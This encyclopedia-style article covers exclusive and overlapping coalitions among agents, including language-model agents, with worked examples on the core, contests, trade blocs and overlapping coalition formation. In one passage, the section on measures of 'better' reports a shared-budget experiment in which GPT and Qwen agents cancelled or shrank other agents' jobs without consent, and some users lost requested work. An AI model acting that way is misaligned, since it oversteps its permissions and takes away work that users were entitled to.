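# Exclusive and overlapping coalitions among autonomous AI agents

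## What exclusive and overlapping coalitions are

A coalition is a set of agents that act together under an agreement and share what they gain. An agent is anything that makes choices to pursue its own ends, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program that works for one of them. Game theorists, economists and computer scientists study which coalitions agents form, how members divide the gains, and when members leave. In most of the classic theory, every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, although people, firms and states often belong to several.

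Suppose a software agent runs on a company's server and hires out its working time. It is offered two jobs, each of which needs a team because it takes more computing power than one server has. The agent can promise all its hours to one team, or it can give 60 percent to one and 40 percent to the other and draw a share from both. In *Stability of Overlapping Coalitions*, Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2009) point out that a robot does not have this choice because it cannot be in two places at once, while a server can run several computations in parallel.

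An exclusive coalition, or bloc, is one whose members belong to no other coalition. Coalitions overlap when they share at least one member, which divides its resources or commitments among them. Claude Code, a programming tool in which copies of the AI model Claude can work as a team, requires teams to be exclusive. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each session has exactly one team, which it cannot share with another session, and teammates cannot start teams of their own. In *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (2025), by contrast, the sensors that supply data for a computer model of a physical system may join several coalitions at once.

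*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies how language-model agents sort themselves into groups. It assumes exclusive groups for practical reasons, since an agent has a limited computing budget and can hold only a limited amount of text in view during one task. But limited resources don't by themselves require exclusive groups. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) also assumes that agents have limited time, money and energy, but lets each agent divide these among several coalitions. The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether a team benefits from having only part of an agent's effort.

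### Value, coalition structures and the core

The value function v gives the amount v(S) that each possible coalition S can earn. A coalition structure is the full list of coalitions that exist at one time. In the classic theory this list is a partition, so every agent belongs to exactly one coalition. The grand coalition is the coalition of all agents.

Agents that dislike their share can deviate by leaving their coalitions, or reducing their participation in them, to do better elsewhere. The core is the set of outcomes from which no group of agents can profitably deviate. In the classic version, each coalition divides exactly what it earns, and for every possible group S the members' payoffs add up to at least v(S), the amount S can earn on its own. If they added up to less, the group could leave, earn v(S), and divide it so that each member is better off.

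Airiau, in *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, gives an example with three agents. A and B can earn 90 together, A and C can earn 80, B and C can earn 70, and all three can earn 120. Suppose that an agent alone earns nothing. If the three agents split the 120 equally, A and B get 80 between them, but they could earn 90 without C. A and B will stay only if they get at least 90 between them, which leaves at most 30 for C. By the same reasoning, B can take at most 40 and A at most 50. These limits add up to exactly 120, so the core contains a single outcome, in which all three work together and A gets 50, B gets 40 and C gets 30.

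If the three together could earn more than 120, there would be several stable splits. If they could earn only 110, there would be none, and breaking into smaller groups would not be stable either. Suppose A and B leave and take 45 each. C, who now has nothing, can offer A 50 out of the 80 that A and C would earn together. B can then make C a better offer, and the counteroffers can continue without end.

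In the classic value function, the worth of a coalition S, written v(S), depends only on its members, so it stays the same whether the agents outside S are scattered or have formed a hostile bloc. This simplification is reasonable for sharing out computing jobs, but poor wherever there is an inter-coalition threat, the prospect that one coalition will attack, exclude or outcompete another.

### One bloc, several blocs, or overlap

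People often confuse three structures: a single bloc of all the agents, several rival blocs, and overlapping coalitions.

In Airiau's example, the grand coalition of all three agents earns 120. If A and B form a bloc that shuts out C, total earnings drop to 90 and C gets nothing. Both arrangements are exclusive, since no agent belongs to two coalitions, but an argument for one doesn't support the other. If everyone gains from merging, that is a reason to form the grand coalition rather than rival blocs. The grand coalition also has no outsiders to fight or exclude.

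Now suppose that each agent splits its time equally between the other two, and that a half-time pair earns half of what it would earn full time. The three pairs then earn 45, 40 and 35, again 120 in total, and the members can divide each pair's earnings so that A ends up with 50, B with 40 and C with 30. If friction in the larger group cut the grand coalition's earnings to 110, the three half-time pairs would still earn 120, and no pair could earn more by working together full time. The example depends heavily on the assumption that half the effort brings half the return, which fails for a job that needs an agent's full attention, because a half-time agent would earn nothing from it.

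*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) uses a single model for both exclusive and overlapping coalitions, in which each agent picks from a list of candidate coalitions. The result is a partition if each agent may pick only one, but the coalitions may overlap if agents can pick more, as when a consultant joins one team for a finance project and another for a logistics project.

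### Why agents form smaller groups

A value function is superadditive if two separate groups never earn less by merging, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any S and T with no members in common. This seems plausible because the merged group could always carry on as its two parts did before. Where it holds, the grand coalition earns at least as much as any set of separate groups combined.

Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, explain why smaller groups may still form. One reason is that superadditivity can fail, because acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal. In their example, two independent farmers merge their farms and share the proceeds. Both may then work with less care and energy, and output may fall despite a better division of labour. Aumann and Dreze include such obstacles in the value function. For instance, coalitions larger than the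 law allows get a value of minus infinity. They do this for consistency, because a law that stops agents from forming a coalition also takes away their power to threaten to form it.

Software agents face costs of this sort too. Guo and colleagues work through an example in which a coalition has, for each skill, the level of its best member, while the cost of coordination grows faster than the number of members. When a third agent joins a pair, average skill rises from 0.58 to 0.70, but the cost of coordination rises from 0.37 to 0.63. The net value drops from 0.21 to 0.07. (By the same formula each of the three agents would score about 0.30 or more alone, so the example counts against the pair as well.)

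That example assumes a cost formula, but experiments with working agents also find drawbacks to larger teams. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams outperform a single agent but use more computing and time, so the net gain depends on what that computing and time are worth. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), some teams of eight included four agents that held no part of the work. Those four sent 62 percent of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

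Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each and made the agents share one overnight computing budget. With the model Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The larger teams also had different jobs to do, so size was not the only difference. When the experimenters added a lead agent to direct the others, the Claude teams scored higher at every size. The disadvantage of a large coalition therefore depends partly on how it organises its work.

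Aumann and Dreze also give reasons why agents may stay in separate coalitions even when merging would raise the total value. One is that agents care about things the value function leaves out. For example, many academics in a small country stay for personal reasons, though they could earn more abroad. These reasons may be hard to measure or communicate convincingly, or everyone may agree to keep them out of salary negotiations.

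The other reason, which Aumann and Dreze credit to the game theorist Michael Maschler, concerns bargaining. Each of three players earns nothing alone, any two earn 8 together, and all three earn 9. Players 1 and 2 happen to meet without player 3. If they make a deal then, they get 4 each. If they invite player 3, each player would probably get 3. They could offer player 3 only ½ and split the remaining 8½, but once player 3 joins, the terms can be renegotiated and the outcome is unpredictable. So they sign without player 3, and the total earned is 8 instead of 9.

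This explains well how an exclusive pair forms, but less well how it survives. Player 3 has nothing to lose and can offer player 1 a payoff of 5, keeping 3 of the 8 they would earn together. The core of this game is empty, so the pair lasts only if its members can commit, that is, bind themselves to a promise so that others can rely on it.

### Partitions and alliance networks

Some sets of agreements do not fit into a partition. Suppose B has one alliance with A and another with C, but A and C have none. In a partition, if B shares a bloc with both A and C, then A and C must share that bloc too. Three agents can form five partitions, from three single-agent blocs to one bloc of three, and none of them describes this situation.

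An alliance network shows which pairs of agents have an alliance. A group in which every pair has an alliance is called a clique. If A is allied with B, and B with C, but A and C are not allied, then A and B form one clique and B and C form another, but the three together do not. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, use networks because a state's allies are not always allied with each other. For example, the United States has alliances with both Israel and Saudi Arabia, and with both Pakistan and India, but the two countries in each pair are not allied.

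An alliance network generally holds less information than a description of overlapping coalitions, although the difference matters little for A, B and C above. If all three pairs of agents have alliances, the network looks the same whether the three share one agreement or each pair has its own. These arrangements can have very different consequences when an agent breaks a promise. Agents also contribute differently to coalitions and alliances. A server that joins two coalitions splits its hours between them, but a state that promises to defend two allies contributes nothing until someone attacks.

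Computer scientists became interested in these structures in the 1990s, when they wanted programs to share tasks, and Cohen credits Shehory and Kraus with the first model of overlapping coalitions. Economists became interested through network formation games, in which self-interested agents choose their own links. *Building social networks under consent* (2019), a survey of that work, starts from a model by Roger Myerson and moves on to pairwise stability, the condition that no agent gains by cutting a link and no two agents both gain by adding one. Interest in these structures is much older in international relations. Jackson and Nei recall Otto von Bismarck's belief that the right set of alliances could keep a peaceful balance of power in Europe.

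Research on AI agents has only partly addressed overlapping coalitions. In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu (2026) let agents at different organisations recruit one another for a task, but they assume one task at a time and leave simultaneous coalitions for future work.

### Three meanings of "better"

Whether exclusive or overlapping coalitions serve agents better depends on the measure used. The measure can be the total that all the agents earn, the payoff of one particular agent, or whether the arrangement lasts without conflict. An arrangement lasts without conflict when no group gains by leaving it and no rival can profitably attack it, shut out its members or outcompete it.

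A structure can win on one of these and lose on another. Maschler's lunch game is enough to show it:

| Arrangement | Total output | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 | Who could gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equal shares | 9 | 3 | 3 | Any two players, who could take 4 each |
| Players 1 and 2 without player 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Player 1 or 2, by joining player 3 |

The grand coalition produces more, players 1 and 2 prefer the pair, and neither arrangement is safe from deviation.

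The conflict between output and stability extends beyond this game. In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, first published in 1996, Jackson and Wolinsky (2003) prove that a network that is both stable and efficient does not always exist. Guaranteeing one requires giving resources to agents that produced nothing. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) treats the same trade-off as a key issue in engineering design.

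Total output can also rise among AI agents while some individuals get less. In the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, but some users lost jobs they had requested. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 never interfered in this way, and they spread results more evenly across users than the GPT agents did.

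## The case for a single exclusive bloc

A single exclusive bloc of all the agents has two advantages. Exclusivity lets each agent give one coalition all its resources and leaves its partners only one set of promises to monitor. Including every agent removes the rivals that a smaller bloc would have to fight. Exclusivity alone does not provide this second advantage, since two hostile blocs may both have fully committed members and still use much of what they gain to fight each other. However, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought a world of two great powers was more stable than a world of many.

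### Undivided resources and one set of promises

Each coalition an agent joins adds to what it must read, however little work it does there. Suppose an agent can hold 100 pages of text in view, and each coalition has 30 pages of plans and messages that all its members must read. An agent in one coalition has 70 pages left for work. In two coalitions it has 40 left, or 20 for each, so each gets less than a third of what a single coalition would get. In four, the reading alone would exceed the limit. Joining a second coalition can still be worthwhile if it has a much better use for the agent's spare capacity, enough to make up for the space lost to the extra reading.

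Promises are also easier to check in a single bloc. Six agents in one bloc have one agreement. If every pair signed its own, there would be 15, and each agent would have to honour five. An agent could promise 60 percent of its hours to each of two teams, and neither team could tell from its own contract that the promises add up to 120 percent. When the agent delivered too little, it could blame the demands of the other team, an excuse that a member of a single bloc doesn't have. A public record of every agent's commitments would remove much of this advantage, but someone would have to keep the record and the agents would have to trust it.

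Exclusive membership also limits the number of arrangements to compare. Six agents can form 203 partitions, few enough for a computer to check them all. If the agents can divide their time between coalitions as finely as they like, there are infinitely many overlapping arrangements, though an organiser could make the number finite by assigning time only in whole hours. But the number of partitions grows quickly, to 115,975 for ten agents and more than 51 trillion for twenty.

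### A contest over a prize

The argument for including everyone starts from the resources that conflict consumes. In economics, a contest is a game in which agents spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. An agent's payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spends. The survey *The theory of contests* points out that the chance of winning can also stand for the fraction of the prize that an agent obtains, so the same mathematics covers rivals that divide a market.

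Suppose six identical agents compete for a prize of 36. Agent i spends rᵢ, all the agents together spend R, and agent i wins with probability rᵢ/R. Its payoff is

36 × rᵢ/R − rᵢ.

The agent should keep spending until one more unit adds one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 36(R − rᵢ)/R² = 1. If all six fight alone and each spends r, then R = 6r and the condition becomes 5/r = 1, so each agent spends 5. It has a one-in-six chance of winning 36, worth 6, so its expected gain is 1. Together the agents spend 30 to win a prize of 36.

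If all six join one bloc, they have no rival and need not spend anything. They split the prize equally and get 6 each.

Now suppose that one agent leaves and the other five act as a single contestant, sharing their spending and any winnings equally. The condition for each side is that 36 times the other side's spending, divided by R², equals 1. Both sides must therefore spend the same amount, x, and the condition becomes 9/x = 1. Each side spends 9 for an even chance of winning 36, which leaves it with 18 − 9 = 9 on average. The lone agent keeps all of its 9, while the other five split theirs and get 1.8 each.

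By the same method, when m united groups compete for a prize V, each group spends V(m − 1)/m² and is left with V/m². The table applies these formulas to an agent considering leaving the bloc.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Agent thinking of leaving | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc of six | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The agent alone against a united five | 18 | 9 | 1.8 |
| The agent alone against a pair and a trio | 24 | 4 | 2 in the pair, 1.33 in the trio |
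| Six agents fighting singly | 30 | 1 | 1 |

A group's earnings here depend on the number of groups, not on the group's size. A lone agent gains by leaving because it doesn't have to share its group's earnings. If two agents left together and the other four stayed united, each of the two would get 4.5, less than the 6 it had in the bloc.

The remaining five also need to coordinate. If each decides separately how much to spend, each bears the full cost of its own spending but gets only a fifth of any prize the group wins. The five then spend a total of 1, while the lone agent spends 5 and wins five times out of six, for a payoff of 25. Each member therefore has a much stronger reason to leave a bloc whose members cannot coordinate.

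### When secession pays

In *When does universal peace prevail?*, Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006) ask why agents fight when they could share the prize peacefully. They conclude that the grand coalition, which includes every agent, is the only equilibrium when agents form groups one after another and each foresees what the rest will do.

In the working paper by Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), spending r costs ½r², so each further unit costs more than the last. The grand coalition of all agents is efficient because any contest between two or more groups uses up part of the prize. An agent that leaves does worse if its departure breaks up the whole bloc. It does better if the others stay together, provided there are at least three agents, or at least five if the others coordinate their spending.

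With six agents and a prize of 36, the formulas give each agent 6 in the grand coalition. If members decide their own spending, an agent that leaves gets 13.5 if the other five stay together, but only 3.5 if they all split up. The five would split up, because each gets 3.5 alone and 3.4 in the group, so an agent that foresees this will not leave. If the five coordinate their spending, an agent that leaves them gets about 7.3 instead of 13.5, which is still more than the 6 it gets in the grand coalition.

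The example with linear costs is less reassuring. The united five get 1.8 each and would get only 1 each if they scattered, so breaking up would hurt them as well. One of them might leave too, hoping to get 4 against the first agent and a united four. That would cut the first agent's payoff to 4 and make it regret leaving. But the remaining four get 1 each whether they stay together or scatter, so the second agent can't be sure of its 4. If it expects them to scatter, it will stay, and the first agent will keep its 9. The stability of the grand coalition therefore depends on how costs rise and on whether the agents that remain can act together.

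The bloc could persuade one agent to stay by offering it 9, which would leave 5.4 for each of the others, far more than the 1.8 they would get after a split. But all six agents can make the same threat to leave, and giving each of them 9 would take 54, when the bloc has only 36. If every agent expects the others to stay together after it leaves, no division of the 36 satisfies everyone, so the core is empty. An equal split is stable if every agent instead expects the others to scatter, because it would then get only 1 by leaving.

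Bloch and colleagues find a similar pattern in contests over a policy. Three agents want the policy set at 0, ½ and 1, and each loses more the further the policy is from its ideal. The winning group sets the policy at its midpoint. In the grand coalition of all three, the policy is ½ and each extremist loses 0.5. If an extremist leaves and the other two decide their spending separately, it loses 0.49, including what it spends on the contest. If the other two coordinate, it loses 0.55 and would have done better to stay.

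These results cover only agents that leave one at a time, and Bloch and colleagues do not allow payments between members. They find the grand coalition's resilience unsatisfying because real conflicts are common, and they suggest that group identity and ethnic belonging may explain some of those conflicts.

The saving on conflict also depends on whether members can commit to a division instead of fighting over the shares. Bloch and colleagues assume that the winners follow a fixed sharing rule. In Garfinkel's (2004) model, members of a winning alliance have to spend again to secure their shares, although alliances still tend to reduce conflict overall. If the six agents in the example formed one bloc and then fought over the 36 with no rule for dividing it, each would end up with 1, the same as without the bloc.

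### Exclusive groups of language-model agents

In their April 2026 study of language-model agents, Guo and colleagues defend exclusive groups by arguing that an agent cannot contribute to several coalitions within the same task episode, just as a worker may have only one project at a time. They attribute this to the combined effect of limits on computing, limits on text, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a model's provider will accept in a given time.

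The game is hedonic, meaning that an agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own coalition. Six agents played it, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. They answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, an agent could say it preferred to be in another group or alone, and one agent moved. A run ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Each of six methods of forming groups was tested in 400 runs, for a total of 2,400.

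Guo and colleagues counted a partition as stable if no single agent preferred to move. The core is a different test that also considers several agents leaving together. Random groups were stable in 28.3 percent of runs, compared with 41.8 percent when agents simply stated a preference, 58.4 percent when they reasoned step by step, and 73.2 percent when they were prompted to work through each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs. That last prompt also raised the accuracy of the groups' answers to 81 percent, from 72 percent when agents simply stated a preference.

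Much of the instability came from agents answering inconsistently. When asked to make the same comparison again, agents gave the same answer 64 percent of the time with the simple question and 86 percent with the detailed prompt. Larger populations were less stable. With the detailed prompt, the share of stable runs fell from 82.3 percent with four agents to 57.2 percent with ten.

These results give little support to a single bloc. The groups had about two members on average, and the scoring formula heavily penalizes large ones. Under it, each of the six agents would score more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any group, while a bloc of all six would have a negative total value. Judged by the scores, the only stable partition is six agents working alone. The agents formed groups anyway, so the stability rates measure how often their stated preferences settled, not how often the groups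 were worth joining. Guo and colleagues also never let agents join two groups, so the experiment can't show that exclusive groups do better than overlapping ones.

Limits on an agent's resources are a sound reason for exclusivity within one episode, but not over a longer period. An agent that can work on only one question at a time can answer the first with one team and the next with another, while keeping its agreements with both. If its provider accepts 1,000 requests an hour, it can use 600 for one team and 400 for the other. The limit on how much text it can process at once is a better reason for exclusivity, because an agent that switches teams has to reload each team's plans and messages. However, its operator can often run a second copy of the model with its own text limit, which takes more computing. Resource limits therefore make overlap less efficient, and whether it is still worthwhile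 depends on the work.

### Exclusive clubs and the agents they shut out

The main objection to exclusive coalitions is that their members can gain by shutting others out, which may stop agents from ever forming a bloc that includes everyone. Trade agreements are a good comparison because one common type is exclusive and another is not.

A customs union is an exclusive coalition, while free trade agreements can overlap. Both remove tariffs between members, but members of a customs union also charge outsiders a common tariff. No member can sign its own trade deal with an outsider, because that would change the shared tariff. Members of a free trade agreement set their own tariffs on outsiders and can sign further agreements without their partners' approval. The United States, for example, has signed several free trade agreements that do not include Canada or Mexico, its partners in the North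 American agreement of the 1990s. The European Union, which is a customs union, needs the approval of all its existing members to admit a new one.

Missios, Saggi and Yildiz (2016), in *External trade diversion, exclusion incentives and the nature of preferential trade agreements*, compare free trade agreements with customs unions in a game with three countries. They find that free trade among all three is a stable outcome when countries can sign free trade agreements, but not when they can only form customs unions.

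In the full working paper, Missios, Saggi and Yildiz (2014) make the three countries, A, B and C, identical except that each exports a different good. Each country first names the partners it wants, then sets its tariffs, and then trades. Any two countries prefer an agreement that excludes the third to free trade among all three. By taxing C's exports, A and B push down the price C receives for them. A and B also sell more to each other and less to C, which weakens C's power to influence prices, so C lowers its tariffs on them.

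If the countries use free trade agreements, A and B cannot keep C out. After signing with B, A can sign a second agreement with C and become a hub, with free access to both other countries. Every country would most like to be the hub. B would then be worse off than under free trade among all three, and B could do the same to A. Neither can rely on the other to stop at one agreement, so the plan to exclude C fails. A hub does not last either, because B and C both gain by signing with each other. Free trade among all three is the only stable outcome.

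A customs union removes the temptation that undermined the plan, because neither A nor B can sign separately with C. Each can therefore count on the other, and a union of two that excludes C is the only stable outcome. World trade rules forbid members of a union from raising their tariffs on outsiders, but Missios and colleagues find that obeying this rule only reduces C's loss from exclusion and does not bring C into the union.

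This result turns one of the best arguments for exclusivity, that it makes commitments more reliable, into an argument against it. Missios and colleagues note that a customs union is less vulnerable to opportunism by one member, because changing its external tariff requires every member's consent. That requirement also makes the members' commitment to keep C out more reliable. Under free trade agreements, the freedom to overlap leads the countries to the inclusive outcome that defenders of a single bloc want.

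Furusawa and Konishi (2003), in *Free Trade Networks*, also find that, for any number of countries, free trade agreements among all of them are stable if the countries are alike. However, customs unions do not always exclude outsiders. Missios and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier model, where countries compete to export the same goods, identical countries do not form a customs union at all. Conconi, in *Trade Bloc Formation Under Imperfect Competition*, finds that customs unions lead towards global free trade if their members coordinate only their tariffs. The objection is strongest where members gain by worsening an outsider's terms, as a large country does with a tariff. Agents that merely pool computing time may have no such gain.

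### Open membership

Defenders of exclusive blocs can reply that a bloc could forbid its members from joining other coalitions and still admit every agent that accepts its terms. On this view, the harm comes from the members' power to refuse applicants.

Yi's work on customs unions supports the reply. Using a model with four countries, *Open Regionalism and World Welfare* (Yi 1996) finds that customs unions lead to global free trade if any country may join, but typically block it if members can turn applicants away. *Free-Trade Areas and Welfare* (Yi 1998) uses a more general version of the model. Under open membership, all countries announce an address at the same time, and those that choose the same address form a union. The only equilibrium in which countries do not choose at random is a single union of all countries. When a new union needs the consent of every proposed member, the usual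 result is two unions of unequal size, because the members of a large union get better terms of trade by limiting its membership. Both rules allow each country only one union, so the difference comes from the right to refuse.

Open membership has to be binding, and the members that benefit from exclusion would have to give up their right to refuse applicants. Open trade blocs are rare, and Seidmann (2004) uses a model of three-country trade negotiations to explain why.

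An agent may also prefer to stay outside an open bloc. Yi finds this problem in his model of free trade areas. Members have to remove their tariffs on each other, while an outsider benefits from the area and can still set all its own tariffs. Free trade among all countries may therefore fail even if any country can join.

The same thing happens in the contest over a prize of 36. An agent that gets 9 by competing alone against the other five as a bloc has no reason to join them for an equal share of 6, even if they would admit it. Bloch and colleagues report that earlier studies of contests with linear costs all assumed open membership and predicted groups of only about half the players.

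## The case for belonging to several coalitions at once

An agent that belongs to only one coalition may have time or skills that the coalition cannot use. Shehory and Kraus (1996) argued in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents* that exclusive membership can therefore waste resources and capabilities. Suppose a van can carry 10 crates, but its team's job fills only 6 spaces. If the van may not join a second team, the other 4 spaces stay empty, even if another team needs space for exactly 4 crates.

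Shehory and Kraus wrote algorithms for agents that cooperate fully, such as programs with a single owner. Each coalition gets one task, and its members contribute the capabilities that the task needs. In outline, the agents share the work of calculating the value of each possible coalition, form the one with the best value, subtract what it uses from its members' capabilities, and repeat with what is left. An agent that has joined one coalition can therefore use its remaining capabilities in others. Some tasks cannot begin until others end, so the agents also have to account for the order.

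The agents can stop at any point and keep the coalitions they have formed so far. However, taking the best offer first does not always produce the best total. Suppose the van can choose between one job that pays 10 for 6 spaces and two jobs that each pay 8 for 5 spaces. The first job pays more per space, but a van that accepts it has no room for either of the smaller jobs, and earns 10 instead of 16. Shehory and Kraus give a bound on how far their algorithms can fall short of the best result.

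*Overlapping Coalition Formation via Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Mamakos and Chalkiadakis, 2018) points out that the early method relies on publicly announcing every agent's capabilities and every coalition's costs. Agents with different owners may want to hide both, and they also need a way to divide what they earn.

### How the model divides an agent

Chalkiadakis and colleagues developed a model of agents that care only about their own payoffs. Each agent has one unit of resource, which could be all its time or all its money. A partial coalition is a list of contributions, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rⱼ is the fraction of its resource that agent j puts in. With three agents, (1, ½, 0) is a coalition in which agent 1 gives everything, agent 2 gives half, and agent 3 takes no part. The value function v gives the amount v(r) that each partial coalition r earns.

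A coalition structure is a list of partial coalitions in which each agent's fractions add up to at most 1. The same coalition can appear twice, because the same agents may do two jobs of the same kind. The members of each coalition divide what it earns, and an agent that contributes nothing to a coalition receives nothing from it. Each agent must get at least as much in total from its coalitions as it could earn alone.

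Exclusive coalitions are the special case in which every fraction is 0 or 1. Like the classic value function, v leaves out any threat from other coalitions.

### Three agents and two jobs

In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, three agents each have 2 units of working time. A job takes 3 units and yields a payoff of 1. Each coalition does one job, and there are always more jobs to do.

If the agents must form exclusive teams, two of them can pool 4 units and finish a job, but the third has only 2 units and earns nothing. A team of all three has 6 units but still does only one job. Either way, the agents earn at most 1 in total.

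If coalitions can overlap, agent 2 can split its time. It gives 1 unit to a job with agent 1 and 1 unit to a job with agent 3, and each of those agents adds 2 units. In the notation above, the coalitions are (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1). Each coalition has exactly the 3 units its job needs, so the agents earn 2 in total.

Overlap also makes this example more stable. With exclusive teams the core is empty, because any two agents can earn 1 together. To keep every pair from leaving, the three payoffs would have to add up to at least 1½, but there is only 1 to share. With overlap, the agents can divide each job's pay in proportion to the time they put in, which gives each of them ⅔. Two agents that left would have 4 units of time, enough for only one job, which pays 1, but they already get 1⅓ together. No group gains by leaving, at least if agents that leave lose their shares in every coalition with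 those that stay.

The result depends on the rule that a coalition does only one job. If a bloc of all three agents could run two jobs, it could assign agent 2 to both and also earn 2. In general, a bloc that can organise its members into internal teams can earn as much as the same agents could through overlapping coalitions, apart from the overhead of running the bloc. The example is therefore an argument against separate blocs and single-task teams, but not against a well-organised grand coalition.

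In that comparison, overlapping coalitions remove the need for a general agreement. Agents 1 and 3 don't have to negotiate with each other, since each only needs a contract with agent 2. This avoids little negotiation among three agents, but it could avoid a lot among three hundred.

### How much overlap can add

Allowing overlap cannot lower the best attainable total in these task games, because agents can still form any set of exclusive teams by each giving everything to one coalition. However, they may choose badly among the extra options.

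The gain from belonging to several coalitions can be arbitrarily large. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give the example of a single agent with w units of time, where each job takes 1 unit and earns the agent 1. The agent earns 1 if it may do only one job and w if it can divide its time, so an agent with 100 units earns 100 times as much. The comparison is rather artificial, since the agent has no partners and gains only because the exclusive version makes it use all 100 units on a job that needs 1.

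The gain from overlap is much smaller when no agent can do a job alone. Suppose all jobs are alike, each needs T units, and every agent has less than T. Exclusive teams can form one after another, each adding one agent at a time until it reaches T. The last agent to join brings less than T, so every team has less than 2T, and the agents left over have less than T between them. If this produces k teams, all the agents together have less than (2k + 1)T units, which is enough for at most 2k jobs. Overlap can therefore at most double the number of jobs done. The three-agent example reaches this limit.

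Overlap often gains nothing. If a fourth agent with 2 units joins the other three, two exclusive pairs can finish two jobs. Overlap would not allow a third, because three jobs need 9 units and the agents have 8.

| Agents with 2 units each | Total units | Jobs finished by exclusive teams | Jobs finished with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
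| 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

With many agents, the gain from overlap is about a third, because each exclusive pair wastes 1 of its 4 units of time. In games like this one, overlap helps only if exclusive teams finish fewer jobs than the agents' combined time would allow.

Belonging to several coalitions also helps less when agents have other uses for their spare time. In another example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, one agent has 4 units of time and the other has 6. Some jobs need 5 units and pay 15, and others need 4 units and pay 10. Working alone, the agents earn 10 and 15, for a total of 25. If they divide their time between two shared 5-unit jobs, they earn 30.

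### The cost of switching

The three-agent example has no slack, because the two jobs need all 6 units. If agent 2 loses even a few minutes moving from one team to the other, the second job fails and the total drops back to 1. If each job needed only 2½ units, exclusive teams would still finish just one job, while overlapping teams would finish two with 5 units. Agent 2 could then lose up to 1 unit, half of its time, and the overlapping teams would still finish both jobs.

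The model's value v(r) can include the cost of setting up a coalition, but not the cost of a member also working elsewhere, because v(r) contains no information about other coalitions. The hedonic game that Guo and colleagues use for language-model agents has the same limitation, which matters little when teams are exclusive but more when a teammate is also busy with another team's work. As one remedy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues mention limiting the number of coalitions each agent may join.

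Agents could avoid some of the overhead by finishing one job before starting the next. *Achieving Multi-Tasking Robots* (2020) describes this as the simple solution when several tasks need the same robot, but finds it unsatisfactory. An obvious drawback is that the second team has to wait. The paper proposes looking instead for tasks that one robot can serve at the same time. For example, a drone with a camera might hover where it can watch over two teams, and so belong to both without switching between them.

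### Infinitely many structures

When agents can divide their time without limit, there are infinitely many possible coalition structures, and there may be no best one. Suppose an agent that gives a fraction r of its time to a job earns r/(1 + r). One full-time job earns ½, two half-time jobs earn ⅔ in total, and ten jobs with a tenth of its time each earn about 0.91 in total. With k equal jobs the total is k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the agent can always earn slightly more by dividing its time further.

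Adding an overhead for each job solves this problem. If each job in the example carries an overhead of 0.1, the agent nets 0.40 from one job, 0.47 from two and 0.45 from three, so it should take two. The overhead that counts against overlap therefore also keeps the number of coalitions small.

Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind (2012), in *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*, solve the problem by allowing only whole units, which they consider realistic for resources such as hours, money or memory. With n agents holding at most Ψ units each, a structure contains at most n(Ψ + 1) coalitions. For three agents with 2 units each, the limit is 9. If every agent has only one unit, the model becomes the classic one with exclusive coalitions.

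### Finding the best structure

A finite number of structures can still be far too many to search. Zick and colleagues prove that finding the best total is hard even if no coalition has more than two members and no agent has more than 3 units. Even under these limits, deciding whether the agents can reach a given total is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

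Their proof can be retold with six specialists, who have one hour each, and four managers, who have three hours each. A manager who works alone for all three hours earns 5. A manager can instead work with any of the three specialists on their own list, earning 2 for each hour. A manager who gets all three specialists therefore earns 6, but one who gets only two earns 4 and would do better alone.

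The four managers can always earn a total of 20 by working alone, and each manager who gets every specialist on their list adds 1. With only six specialists, at most two managers can fill their lists. The total can reach 22 only if two of the lists cover all six specialists without sharing a name. This is easy to check for four managers, but for hundreds it is a well-known hard problem called exact cover.

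Overlap makes choosing the best set of pairs computationally hard. If each agent could join only one pair, this would be a matching problem, for which efficient algorithms have existed since the 1960s. The difference disappears for larger teams, because choosing the best exclusive teams of three is also NP-complete. An organiser that already has to form large exclusive teams therefore has less computational reason to avoid overlap.

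The problem becomes manageable when each agent can work with only a few others. Zick and colleagues draw a network that links any two agents that could earn something together. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, an algorithm can start from the agents at the ends of the branches, which each have only one possible partner. For each number of hours the partner might give such an agent, the algorithm works out the most the agent can add to the total. It then uses these figures to do the same for the partner, and continues inwards until it has covered the whole network. An organisation in which people work only with their own manager and staff forms a tree.

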